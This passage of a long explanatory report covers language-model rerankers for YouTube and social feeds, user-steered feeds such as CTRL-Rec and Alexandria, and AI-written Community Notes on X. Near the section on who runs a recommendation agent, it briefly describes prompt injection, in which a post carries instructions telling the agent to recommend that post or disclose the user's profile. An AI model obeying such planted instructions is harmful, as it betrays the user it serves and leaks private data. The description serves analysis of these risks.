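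In a study on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, researchers assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks (Northwestern University, 2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one diversified what people saw. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. A company that sells advertising would still want to know whether people spent as much time on the platform.

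### Rerankers that amplify what someone already watches

In the X experiment, the language model only labelled posts, and a fixed rule moved them. A model can also choose the order itself, given a person's viewing history and a list of candidates. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on YouTube recommendations.

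They started from the browsing records of American adults, collected in 2021 and 2022. The records listed only the videos people had watched, so automated accounts replayed those videos and saved the 30 that YouTube recommended beside each one. This produced 9,848 sessions from 97 people. Each session had ten watched videos and a list of candidates. GPT-4o-mini, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Qwen3.8 then read a short summary of every video and reordered the candidates.

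Each model ranked videos under two prompts. The first contained only an instruction to match the person's recent viewing. The second added instructions to broaden the range of topics and viewpoints while staying relevant, and to demote conspiratorial or extreme political videos. The table shows how often a randomly chosen problematic video ranked above a randomly chosen unproblematic one from the same list. A value of 50% would mean the ranking favoured neither.

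| Ranking | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation only | 61% | 50% | 62% |
| Personalisation with constraints | 43% | 24% | 29% |

YouTube's own order scored 48%, so two of the three models, without constraints, moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up for people whose histories already contained them. The rank-weighted share of such videos in the top five places rose from 20% to 35%. The constraints reversed this on every model and cut the share to between 10% and 15%, below YouTube's own level.

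The amplification follows from the task, because a model that tries to match someone's history picks up the political slant of the videos along with their subject. A simpler program that compared the videos' embeddings, without a language model, favoured problematic videos even more often (68%), so the weakness isn't specific to language models. An engineer can also instruct a language model to avoid such videos, which isn't possible with the embedding comparison.

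It is unclear why GPT-5.6 Sol didn't amplify these videos. In a separate test, it declined explicit requests to favour partisan videos 590 of 600 times. Its developer's safeguards may also have influenced its ordinary rankings, but Ghasemian and colleagues couldn't observe this influence directly. A platform that relied on such behaviour could lose the protection by switching models, even if it kept the same prompt.

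The constraints made the rankings less relevant. Ghasemian and colleagues identified the candidate most similar to the next video each person watched, then measured how often it ranked above another candidate. With the constrained prompt, this happened 51–55% of the time, 7 to 9 percentage points less than with pure personalisation. YouTube scored 50%, but it doesn't appear to rank by similarity, so scoring higher than YouTube on this measure means little. The constrained rankings were also no more politically diverse than YouTube's, although the prompt asked for diversity.

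Nobody watched videos from these reordered lists, so the results describe what people would have been offered. The main analysis covers only right-leaning sessions, because the data contained few left-leaning ones and little problematic material from the left.

The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4o-mini labeled the videos, and when the researchers checked its labels, human annotators considered only 62% of the videos it flagged to be problematic. Some of the videos that the constraints pushed down were therefore probably harmless. The two human annotators also agreed only moderately before a third person settled their differences.

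### A weight, a limit or a trained habit

Engineers can add a safety goal to a recommender in at least three ways: include it as a term in the score, set a limit that no score can override, or train the model to meet it. A method for protecting people at risk of self-harm shows how the first approach works and where it can fail.

Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a reranker called RankAid. An ordinary recommender first predicts how likely a person is to want each film, on a scale from 0 to 1. RankAid then adjusts the prediction:

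score = predicted interest − α × vulnerability × risk + β × vulnerability × therapeutic value

The lowest possible score is zero. Vulnerability ranges from 0 for a stable person to 1 for someone in an extreme crisis. The film's risk and therapeutic value are also rated from 0 to 1, and a language model estimates both in advance from the title, genre and synopsis. The weights α and β control how strong the penalty and the bonus are. For a stable person, both terms are zero and the ranking doesn't change.

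Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues set both weights to 0.2 in their experiment. The table applies the formula to someone in an extreme crisis. It uses the average risk and therapeutic value of the films that the model labelled harmful or therapeutic, but the figures for the person's predicted interest are invented.

| | Harmful film | Therapeutic film |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted interest | 0.90 | 0.60 |
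| Penalty for risk | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Bonus for therapeutic value | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Score | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The harmful film still ranks first because it leads by 0.30 in predicted interest and the safety terms reduce that lead by only 0.22. Raising α to 0.5 would reverse the order, with the harmful film scoring 0.54 and the other 0.64. But any weight that still allows a trade-off between interest and safety can be too small for someone with a strong enough interest in harmful films.

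A hard limit removes that possibility. If the platform excludes every film with a risk above 0.5 for people in crisis, it won't show them the harmful film in the example, even if its predicted interest is 1. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) use such a limit in a six-week study of 664 people, with a browser extension that hides any post or comment above a set level of toxicity.

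A hard limit also enforces the labelling model's mistakes. It hides a wrongly labelled but harmless film from everyone it covers, whereas with a weighted term the film can still reach someone who very much wants to see it. If a platform had applied a hard limit using the YouTube labels, more than a third of the videos it blocked might have been acceptable. A limit also treats a film with a risk of 0.49 as entirely safe and one with 0.51 as forbidden. A hard limit therefore suits harms that are severe and easy to identify, while a weight is better for material that is merely worse than the alternatives.

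Piccardi and colleagues' rule for X moved all hostile posts below the rest, so high predicted engagement couldn't lift one back up, but people could still find it if they kept scrolling. The constrained YouTube prompt had less predictable effects because it told each model to demote problematic videos without specifying how far. GPT-4o-mini demoted them much less than the other two models did.

Fixed penalties have a further weakness, because recommendations can change what people want. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues cite earlier research in which constant penalties on problematic content failed, or even increased harm in the long run, when users' preferences changed. Suppose a platform always subtracts 0.2 from a harmful video's score. If a person's predicted interest is 0.5 in that video and 0.4 in a harmless one, the harmless video ranks higher, at 0.4 to 0.3. After a bad month in which the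 person watches similar material elsewhere on the platform, their predicted interest in the harmful video rises to 0.8. The same penalty now leaves the harmful video ahead, at 0.6 to 0.4, and watching it raises the next prediction further.

RankAid increases the penalty as the person becomes more vulnerable. In a simulation using public film ratings, harmful films made up 9.2% of the top ten recommendations for a stable person and fell to zero by a vulnerability of 0.56. The share of therapeutic films rose from 53% to 94%. Accuracy, measured by how close to the top the ranker placed films that people had rated highly, fell by 26%, and by 32% at the highest vulnerability. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues call this decline slight, which understates it, but a less accurate list of films is a minor drawback if it keeps someone safe.

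The simulation doesn't test what happens when preferences shift, because the researchers raised each person's vulnerability but left their predicted interests unchanged. If a crisis drew someone towards bleak films, their predicted interest could still outweigh the penalty, as in the table. The ratings data also included no clinical information, so the study can't show whether the "therapeutic" films would comfort anyone. The method requires an estimate of each person's mental state, which the researchers assume another system will supply. A wrong estimate could leave someone in danger unprotected, and even a correct one would be sensitive data for an entertainment company to hold.

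*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the third approach and trains the recommender itself. The system recommends films and games in conversation, where people often reveal what they need to avoid. In one example, someone choosing a film for an eight-year-old girl asks for one about a woman who fights monsters, and mentions a severe phobia of firearms. *Resident Evil* fits the plot but features firearms, so *Coraline* is a better choice.

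To train and test such a system, Hao and colleagues built a database that rates films against 20 kinds of personal sensitivity. A film's risk is a weighted average of its severity ratings, from 0 to 3, for categories such as violence and frightening scenes, scaled to between 0 and 1. For example, if violence counts for three quarters of a particular sensitivity and frightening scenes for one quarter, a film rated 2 for violence and 1 for frightening scenes has a risk of (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1) / 3, or 0.58. If the film contains a specific trigger the person wants to avoid, such as the death of an animal, the risk is 1 regardless of the average.

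Training has two stages. The model first learns from examples to write out which candidates would be unsafe for this person and then list only the others. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for relevant suggestions and penalises it for unsafe ones. Relevant suggestions are much rarer than safety judgments, so adding up the raw rewards could give relevance too little weight. Hao and colleagues avoid this by putting each type of reward on a common scale before adding them.

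SafeCRS reportedly cuts safety violations by up to 96.5% compared with the system that gave the best recommendations, which was not necessarily the safest. If that system had made an unsafe suggestion 20% of the time, a 96.5% cut would leave 0.7%. On films, SafeCRS came close to zero violations, and its recommendations were as good as or better than GPT-4's, so improving safety apparently did little to reduce relevance.

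The same database supplies the penalties in training and the answers in the test, so a film that it wrongly lists as safe would look safe in both. The reported cut does not account for such errors. Training also makes unsafe suggestions less likely, but not impossible. To avoid recommending a film about suicide to a person who has asked to avoid the subject, a platform could train the model and still check its final list against a hard limit.

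### Who chooses what to demote

All three approaches require someone to decide what counts as harmful. This is fairly easy when a person has asked to avoid needles, but much harder with political attitudes. Refusing to compromise with the other party is one of the eight attitudes in the X experiment, yet some voters elect politicians to do that. Social distrust is another, but readers have good reason for it when a journalist exposes corruption.

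Requiring four of the eight attitudes protects many such posts, but the threshold of four is also a choice. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggests that a shorter list might be enough. Only three attitudes predicted colder feelings by the end of the study: partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and biased evaluation of facts. If a new experiment confirmed this, a platform could get a similar benefit while judging fewer opinions.

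Defenders of reranking can argue that engagement ranking isn't neutral either, since it amplified hostility towards political opponents in the test by Milli and colleagues. Reranking is also less severe than removal. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers behind the X experiment, told Northeastern University that the team chose not to remove any posts because of concerns about censorship. The difference matters less to people who write hostile posts, since participants saw about 90% fewer such posts.

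Publishing the criteria would help. Piccardi and colleagues disclosed their eight attitudes and the threshold. Piccardi writes in *Down-ranking polarizing content lowers emotional temperature on social media* that they also released the reranking tool as open source. People who object can therefore argue about a particular definition. X, by contrast, withholds the prompts it uses to label posts.

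Consent is a stronger reply, but only the participating readers agreed to the changed feed, not the people whose posts were demoted. This seems acceptable when a reader chooses the filter, because nobody is entitled to a particular person's attention. If a platform applied the same filter to everyone by default, people whose posts were demoted would lose much of their audience without a say. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) presents the method as a way for users to gain more control over their own feeds, which would avoid this problem.

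An outside audit could check whether the filter treats both sides alike. The X experiment found no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans in how their feelings changed. This result is reassuring about the effect on readers, although two thirds of the participants were Democrats, which makes a difference harder to detect. It also doesn't show that the model labels both sides' posts by the same standard. To test that, an auditor could swap the party names in a set of posts and see whether the scores change, much as Fasching and Lelkes swapped group names in hateful sentences.

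### Why platforms hold back

The amount of computing required depends heavily on the design. In the YouTube test, the model received up to 40 summaries of at most 150 words for each list, or about 8,000 tokens. A platform with 100 million users who each load ten lists a day would process 8 trillion tokens daily, and nearly all of that work would be specific to one person at one moment. If the platform instead used the model to label each new post once, it would process 50 billion tokens a day, 160 times fewer, assuming 50 million new posts a day and 1,000 tokens per post, including the instructions. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues label their films in advance partly for this reason.

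Speed is a related obstacle. Piccardi and colleagues' extension delayed the feed by about three seconds when someone first opened it. Volunteers put up with this, but a company competing for attention would not. Labelling posts as they arrive would avoid most of the delay.

Lost viewing time is harder to fix through engineering. The platform's owner takes that loss immediately, while most of the benefits of a less hostile public go to other people. Stafford thinks this is why platforms have converged on ranking by engagement. The platform might recover some of the loss if calmer feeds kept people loyal for longer, as Facebook's quality terms did over two years, but nobody has run a hostility reranker long enough to test this.

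Browser extensions let researchers and users reorder feeds without the platforms' cooperation, but they reach few people. Of the 4,293 people who began screening for the X experiment through one of its two recruitment services, only 1,753 managed to install the extension and open X, largely because the others were using phones or unsupported browsers.

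## Feeds that users steer in their own words

In most of the reranking experiments, researchers decided which posts to demote. A language model can also let users decide, by interpreting a request such as "fewer posts that make me angry" and judging posts against it. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this fast enough for a large platform. The earlier Twitter study that ranked posts by what people said they wanted had to ask them about each post, whereas a written request can cover every post at once.

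### From a request to a score

CTRL-Rec keeps the ordinary ranking score, a weighted sum of predictions like X's, and adds one term:

score = ordinary score + *w* × match with the request

The match estimates how satisfied a person who made this request would be with the item. The weight *w* sets how much the request counts.

A language model estimates the match by rating the item from 1 to 5. Carroll and colleagues average the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each, which gives a finer score than taking only the most likely rating. For a furious political post, the model might give a 70% probability to 1, 20% to 2 and 10% to 3. The average is 1.4, or 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A photo of a neighbour's garden might get 4.6, or 0.9. The table combines these ratings with invented ordinary scores.

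| | Angry post | Garden photo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Match with the request | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Total if *w* is 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Total if *w* is 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The request reverses the order only if *w* is above 0.375, so a platform could offer the control and still set the weight too low for the request to change the order. Platforms typically choose such weights by testing them on users, and a company that judges those tests by engagement has a reason to keep *w* small. Carroll and colleagues note that a platform could let users set *w* themselves.

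Asking a large model to rate every item for every request would be far too slow, so CTRL-Rec uses the large model only to produce training examples. Two encoders, one for requests and one for items, then learn to reproduce the large model's ratings, a pairing also used in X's Phoenix retrieval. Because the platform can encode the items in advance, a new request requires only one new embedding. Carroll and colleagues estimate that, with ten million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, this is at least 100 million times more efficient than having the large model rate every item for each request.

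This speed lets the request influence retrieval as well as ranking. If X collects 70 posts and 65 of them are angry, a reranker has only five calm posts to move up. CTRL-Rec can search the whole pool of posts for more.

The example request also shows two limits of the method. CTRL-Rec scores items one at a time, so it can push angry posts down but can't follow an instruction to show half as many. Also, different things make different people angry. The formula can include information about the user, but in training the large model rated how well each item matched the request, apparently without seeing the user's history. A system trained this way would probably demote posts that make people in general angry, rather than those that anger the particular user.

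### Simulated users and film enthusiasts

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on films because public data on social media posts are rarely both current and linked to engagement. They trained it on 220,000 simulated judgements about films from MovieLens, a public collection of ratings for about 87,000 films. Language models generated the film summaries and the requests, and scored how well they matched.

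The researchers tested CTRL-Rec in a simulation that paired MovieLens users and tried to make one user's ten recommendations resemble the other's. Another language model played the first user, writing a request and revising it up to three times after seeing the results. Filters for genre and decade alone closed much of the gap between the lists. Adding CTRL-Rec closed about 30% of the remaining gap for the most similar pairs and up to about 45% for more distant ones. The simulated user was told which list to aim for. Real users have no such target, so the result shows how far someone could steer the system if they knew exactly what they wanted.

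The researchers then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using filters alone and eight minutes using both filters and CTRL-Rec.

| | Filters only | Filters and CTRL-Rec |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of controlling recommendations (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ability to express preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
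| Effort (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and interest weren't statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that CTRL-Rec doesn't reduce engagement, but a study of 19 people can't rule out a loss large enough to matter to a platform. The participants were film enthusiasts, some recruited through the researchers' personal connections, and they could see which version had the new feature. This may have raised their ratings. It is less likely to explain the drop in films they had already watched.

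The study also gave the request an unusually large weight, 0.995. Carroll and colleagues ranked the films once by request and once by predicted engagement, then combined each film's two positions. If the weights add up to one, engagement had a weight of 0.005. With 87,000 films, that can still affect the order. A film ranked 10th for the request and 20,000th for engagement would score 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 20,000, or about 110. A film ranked 100th on both would score 100 and place higher, since lower scores are better. The participants therefore tried a feed that followed their request closely and used engagement mainly to choose among good matches. A platform that depends on advertising is unlikely to give requests that much weight.

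### A library of 78 values

Some people may find it easier to choose from a list than to write a request. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that lets users of X raise or lower posts according to 78 values, such as "Wisdom", "Cheerful" and "Adherence to norms". They began with 145 values from six academic lists. They dropped values, such as diversity of content, that a model couldn't recognise in a single post, and merged those that usually appeared together.

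The extension collects about 70 posts from X's For You feed. GPT-4o-mini rates how strongly each post expresses each value the user has chosen, from 0 to 2. The extension multiplies each rating by the user's weight for that value, which runs from −1 to 1, and ranks the posts by the sum. If a user gives "Cheerful" a weight of 0.8 and "Offensive content" a weight of −1, a joke rated 2 for cheerful and 1 for offensive scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. It ranks below an inoffensive joke rated 1 for cheerful, which scores 0.8. Engagement affects this feed only through X's choice of the 70 posts.

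The model agreed with human annotators 81% of the time about whether a value was present. Its ratings of a value's strength were closer to the annotators' average than a typical annotator's were, so some of its errors reflect how vague the values are.

In interviews, 10 of 12 participants preferred the full library to a single academic list. Kolluri and colleagues then gave 257 people either the full library or one of the six lists for ten minutes. On average, the 44 people with the full library used about half of its values, and 61.5% of the values were each used by fewer than half of the group. This supports offering a wide choice, since a short list would leave out values that matter to some people. But the extension's opening screen may have influenced what people chose. "Collectivism", one of the values people most often lowered, was among the five that everyone saw first.

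### The case for an agent of one's own

Both systems leave the platform's recommender in place. *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) argues for replacing it with an agent, a language model that can use other software to find and rank content for one person. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, had earlier called such agents "Attention Guardians" in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024).

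They find four faults in current recommenders. Recommenders learn what a post is about and who might like it from the behaviour of millions of people, so they depend on mass surveillance. Recommenders also improve with more data, which favours huge platforms and gives a few owners power over what billions of people see. They infer preferences from behaviour, although people often click on things they would rather not have seen. And users can't inspect or correct them.

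A language model can interpret a post directly and ask the user what they want. Lazar and colleagues argue that a recommendation agent built on one therefore doesn't need data on everyone else's behaviour, or a huge platform to supply it. The agent would keep a description of the user's preferences in ordinary language, which the user could read and edit. It would also remember what it had already shown them, so it could consider the balance of the whole feed. It could search several platforms at once, which would make it easier for the user to leave any one of them.

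The argument is strongest on inspection and correction, since a sentence about one's preferences is much easier to edit than a network's parameters. It is weaker on surveillance. Carroll and colleagues keep the engagement score partly because people state only a small part of what they like, and the system has to infer the rest from behaviour. An agent could learn from its own user's behaviour without collecting anyone else's, but nobody has shown that this would work as well.

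Lazar and colleagues concede that if online debate is hostile because people are hostile, better recommenders may not improve it. They note that agents at the time still struggled with fairly simple web browsing, a limit that has since eased. They also acknowledge that finding candidate posts may require a central service, which would bring back some of the concentration of power, and that agents could make social media less social, because people would send software to read posts instead of meeting one another there.

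### What platforms offer now

Instagram's Your Algorithm tool shows users a list of topics drawn from their activity and lets them change it. According to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, Instagram began testing the tool for Reels, its short videos, in October 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that recommendations had left people with less power to shape their feeds through the accounts they follow. The tool doesn't restore that power, because users can't ask it for more posts from those accounts (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Mosseri wants the tool to become central to Instagram, and PetaPixel's *Instagram Wants to Expand ‘Your Algorithm’ That Curates Your Feed* (2026) reports tests of a version that opens from the home screen.

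Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets users request changes to their feeds in their own words. In February 2026, it introduced Dear Algo in four countries. Users publish a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want more or less of, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days. Others can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds, as The Indian Express' *No more menu diving* explains. In June, Threads added a private version, in which requests last one, three or seven days. Сизов (2026), in *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*, gives the example of asking for more baseball and less stressful news.

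According to Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option*, YouTube has launched a similar tool, and X uses its Grok chatbot to help people refine their interests. Bluesky goes further by letting outsiders build whole feeds. Carroll and colleagues cite Bonsai, a 2025 project that uses language models to build such feeds.

| Tool | What users can change | What engagement still influences |
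|---|---|---|
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | Topics | Apparently, which posts on a topic appear |
| Threads' requests | Mostly topics, for up to seven days | Apparently, which posts on a topic appear |
| Alexandria | Weights on 78 values | Which posts X supplies |
| CTRL-Rec | Anything a model can judge in a single item | Part of the score |

Meta's tools therefore seem to change a feed's topics but not its objective. Someone who asks for more baseball may get the baseball posts most likely to start an argument. A request for less stressful news comes closer to changing the objective, but it is unclear how much weight Threads gives such a request relative to predicted engagement.

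Topic controls may help Meta. The company can learn from them about interests it hasn't yet inferred, and Сизов describes them as a way to increase engagement. But honouring requests for fewer provocative posts could reduce the time people spend in the app.

### Whether people will use them

Lazar and colleagues cite research that at most a few percent of people use the controls recommenders offer. Social Media Today expects few people to use Meta's new tools and thinks they mainly benefit the company by reassuring users. Usage figures for the tools don't appear to be public.

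Low use of older controls is weak evidence about how much people would use better ones. Carroll and colleagues cite research that the older controls are often ineffective, and one of Alexandria's participants complained of drifting back to unwanted topics after marking posts "Not Interested". Writing one sentence is also less work than marking hundreds of posts. Even a small share of users can be many people. Threads had 141.5 million daily mobile users in January 2026, according to the market research firm Similarweb, and 3% of them would be over four million.

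But better controls do little for people who never use them, so the platform's default ranking still matters. The studies can't show how many people would keep using the controls, because both lasted only minutes and paid participants to try them.

### When people ask for one thing and click on another

Suppose the person who asked for fewer angry posts keeps opening them. The recommender learns from this and raises the angry post's ordinary score from 0.80 to 0.95. With *w* at 0.5, the post's total is now 1.00, so it ranks above the garden photo, whose total is 0.95. The request is still active but no longer changes the order of these two posts.

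Lazar and colleagues argue, against a possible defence of engagement ranking, that clicks don't always show what a person really wants. In their view, choices reveal real preferences only when people have good information, good alternatives and control over their own behaviour. Someone who opens an infuriating post at midnight may lack all of these. Requests can mislead too, since people also ask for long history documentaries and then skip them.

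Mosseri makes a commercial version of the objection. Users often ask Instagram to show them the accounts they follow, but he says that on a chronological feed engagement can fall by half and satisfaction drops sharply. He made these comments while Australia was consulting on whether to force platforms to offer such a feed (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). The fall is much larger than the 10% drop in time spent on Instagram in the 2020 experiment, though the two measures differ and Instagram has since changed. Mosseri also has an interest in the outcome. His claim is only about chronological order. Instagram could instead rank posts from followed accounts by quality or by a user's written request, and many people might prefer that to both the chronological feed and the current one.

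When people keep opening posts they asked not to see, the system could point this out and ask whether the request still stands. Threads instead lets requests expire, so people have to renew them at least once a week, while their clicks count automatically. Kolluri and colleagues leave open whether people would eventually return to engagement ranking. Researchers could test this by giving people each kind of feed for several months and then letting them choose which to keep.

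### Harmful and one-sided requests

Someone with an eating disorder might ask for posts about extreme dieting, and a partisan might ask only for posts that make the other side look corrupt. Kolluri and colleagues warn of a "values-based filter bubble", because the values people choose are related to their politics. The Twitter study partly supports this worry, since ranking by stated preference mostly removed posts by people's opponents and attacks on their own side.

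Lazar and colleagues think the fear of filter bubbles is overblown because people can already isolate themselves and most don't. This is somewhat reassuring, but isolating oneself currently takes effort, and a good agent would do it in response to one sentence. A better answer to the fear is that users can also ask for variety, which engagement ranking gives them no direct way to do. One of Carroll and colleagues' example requests is for respectful posts from a different perspective.

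Dangerous requests need a hard limit, because a heavily weighted request could outweigh any penalty in CTRL-Rec's ordinary score. Removing posts that break the rules wouldn't help with dieting posts that are permitted but bad for a particular person, so a system that accepts free-form requests would also have to refuse some requests.

### Who runs the agent

Lazar and colleagues expect that if large technology companies control the development of agents, they will build ones that continue surveillance. An agent could learn more intimate things than a feed does, because people would tell it directly. A request to stop showing baby clothes, for example, might reveal a miscarriage. Users would probably come to trust the agent, which would make it effective for political persuasion or, if advertisers paid its provider, for selling things.

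Their main answer is to run the model on the user's own device or in encrypted cloud storage and computing, with the user in control of the profile. Small open models make this increasingly practical. Neither research system works this way yet. Alexandria sends posts to OpenAI's models, and CTRL-Rec is designed for the platform to run.

A private agent would still be open to prompt injection, in which a post contains instructions to the model, perhaps to recommend the post or disclose the user's profile. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that no system built on a language model was secure against this in 2024. The agent's provider would also need income. Lazar and colleagues suggest giving the agent a monthly budget to pay for content, which would reduce dependence on advertising but put poorer users at a disadvantage. The agent would also need access to posts, and platforms that earn money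 from their own feeds have a strong reason to refuse it. Lazar and colleagues therefore place their hopes in regulators and in open networks, where an agent can collect posts without a platform's permission.

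## Community Notes written by language models and judged by people

Platforms have little reason to open their feeds to outside agents, but X makes an exception for Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under misleading posts. Anyone can apply to run a language model that proposes notes. Volunteers rate the proposals, and their ratings determine which notes the public sees. X publishes the scoring code and data, so outsiders can measure how well the system works.

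Volunteers have written and rated notes since January 2021, when the programme was called Birdwatch. Most notes never appear publicly, but those that do seem to reduce sharing. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X, cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared on a post. Earlier notes can prevent more sharing, which is a strong argument for letting models write them.

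### How bridging selects a note

If X used a majority vote, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. X instead uses bridging, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both rate well. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the core of the algorithm:

predicted rating = general mean + rater's term + note's term + (rater's position × note's position)

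The general mean reflects how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful, and the rater's term reflects how generous that rater is. The positions lie on an axis of disagreement that the algorithm learns from past ratings. This axis closely matches politics, although the algorithm is given no data on who is on the left or right. The algorithm finds the values that best reproduce the actual ratings. The note's own term is its helpfulness score, and the note appears if this score passes a threshold set by X.

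Suppose 40 left-leaning people (position −1) and 10 right-leaning people (position +1) rate the same two notes. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The general mean is 0.2, the raters' terms are zero and the threshold is 0.4, all invented for the example.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
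| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Note's position | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's own term | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

For note A, the formula gives left-leaning raters 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and right-leaning raters 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0, which matches their actual ratings. The note's position accounts for its one-sided support, so its own term stays small. Bridging changes the result here because most of the raters came from one side. If 25 people from each side had rated note A, its average would have been only 0.5, and a plain average would have kept it hidden too.

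The algorithm also pulls every note's term towards zero, which matters most when a note has few ratings (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). If this pull had the same effect as five extra ratings that all point to a term of zero, Note B's term would be 0.30 after five ratings, 0.40 after ten and 0.55 after fifty. On X, a note generally needs at least ten ratings to appear. Another filter holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised, even if most of those ratings are positive (R Street Institute, *AI Writers on Community Notes*).

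### How a model earns the right to write

X opened the programme to AI writers in mid-2025 and admitted the first one that September. The operator of an AI writer needs an X account with a verified phone number and email address. According to X's developer documentation, each note can have up to 280 characters and must link to a source.

A new AI writer has to pass three automated tests on its latest 50 notes before volunteers see any of them. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. The third test uses ClaimOpinion, a small model trained on past ratings to predict whether people will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. None of the tests checks whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

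After admission, a writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its recent notes that raters approved minus the number they rejected, divided by all its recent notes. If raters approve 18 of 100 notes and reject 3, the hit rate is 15%. A rate of 5% allows about 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. A writer that improves from 10% to 20% can go from 5 approved notes a day to 100, after subtracting rejections. The limit discourages spam but also gives developers a strong reason to predict what raters will like.

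AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have questioned, for example by requesting a note or asking the Grok chatbot whether a post is true. The smallest list has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests. The largest has about 24,400 posts with weaker signs of demand, and only writers with a good record can use it. The largest list is valuable because posts reach it sooner. The median age of its posts is about three hours, compared with ten hours on the smallest list.

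### X's own writer

X's own Community Writer is the largest AI writer. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared. It follows the same admission rules and limits as other AI writers, and X has published its code. The table shows what happened to the posts Community Writer took from the largest list over four weeks.

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| On the list | 682,889 |
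| Kept by a model that predicts whether a note could succeed | 116,649 |
| Given a draft note | 76,787 |
| Given a note that volunteers could rate | 8,981 |
| Given a note that appeared publicly | 946 |

People make the final decision, but by then models have filtered out nearly 99% of the posts. Most of those probably needed no note, but some did. The full list included 73% of the posts on which a human-written note appeared during those weeks, and the first filter cut that to 56%. Human writers cover some of the posts that models miss, and 30% of posts with a visible note had no AI proposal.

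X says that its users, not the company or an AI, control which notes appear. Volunteers do decide whether to approve each note, but they can only approve notes that someone has proposed, and X's model now proposes more than half of those that appear. Bridging can't detect bias in which posts a writer picks. Suppose a writer proposed notes on 60% of one party's misleading posts and 30% of the other's. Even if every note were accurate and won approval from both sides, the first party's misleading posts would be corrected twice as often. Researchers could look for such a pattern in X's public data.

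### How AI notes compare with human ones

The share of notes written by AI grew quickly. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to the news site Indicator.

Most AI-written notes seem to add to what people write rather than replace it. R Street Institute found that people kept writing roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026. But AI-written notes may be displacing some human ones among the notes that appear. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes appearing each day grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If X's writer still produced 52% of them at the end of that period, everyone else, including other AI writers, produced about 89 notes for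 every 100 that had appeared in total a year earlier.

Studies of how often AI notes are approved seem to conflict, but they made different comparisons. Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. R Street compared all AI notes with all human notes, as did De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*.

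| Study | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

AI writers have an advantage in the first two studies because they work only on posts that users have questioned, while people can write about any post, including ones that hardly anyone sees. Li and Bakker's comparison removes this advantage but puts the model at a disadvantage. X made posts available to their model only after enough users had flagged them, so 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and a note with few ratings is less likely to pass the threshold.

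To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes then scored slightly higher than human ones, at 0.21 against 0.18. When the same person rated both kinds of note, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the model's note was rated higher in 54% of the rest. So people probably liked the model's notes a little more, and much of the large gap in the first two studies may come from the choice of posts.

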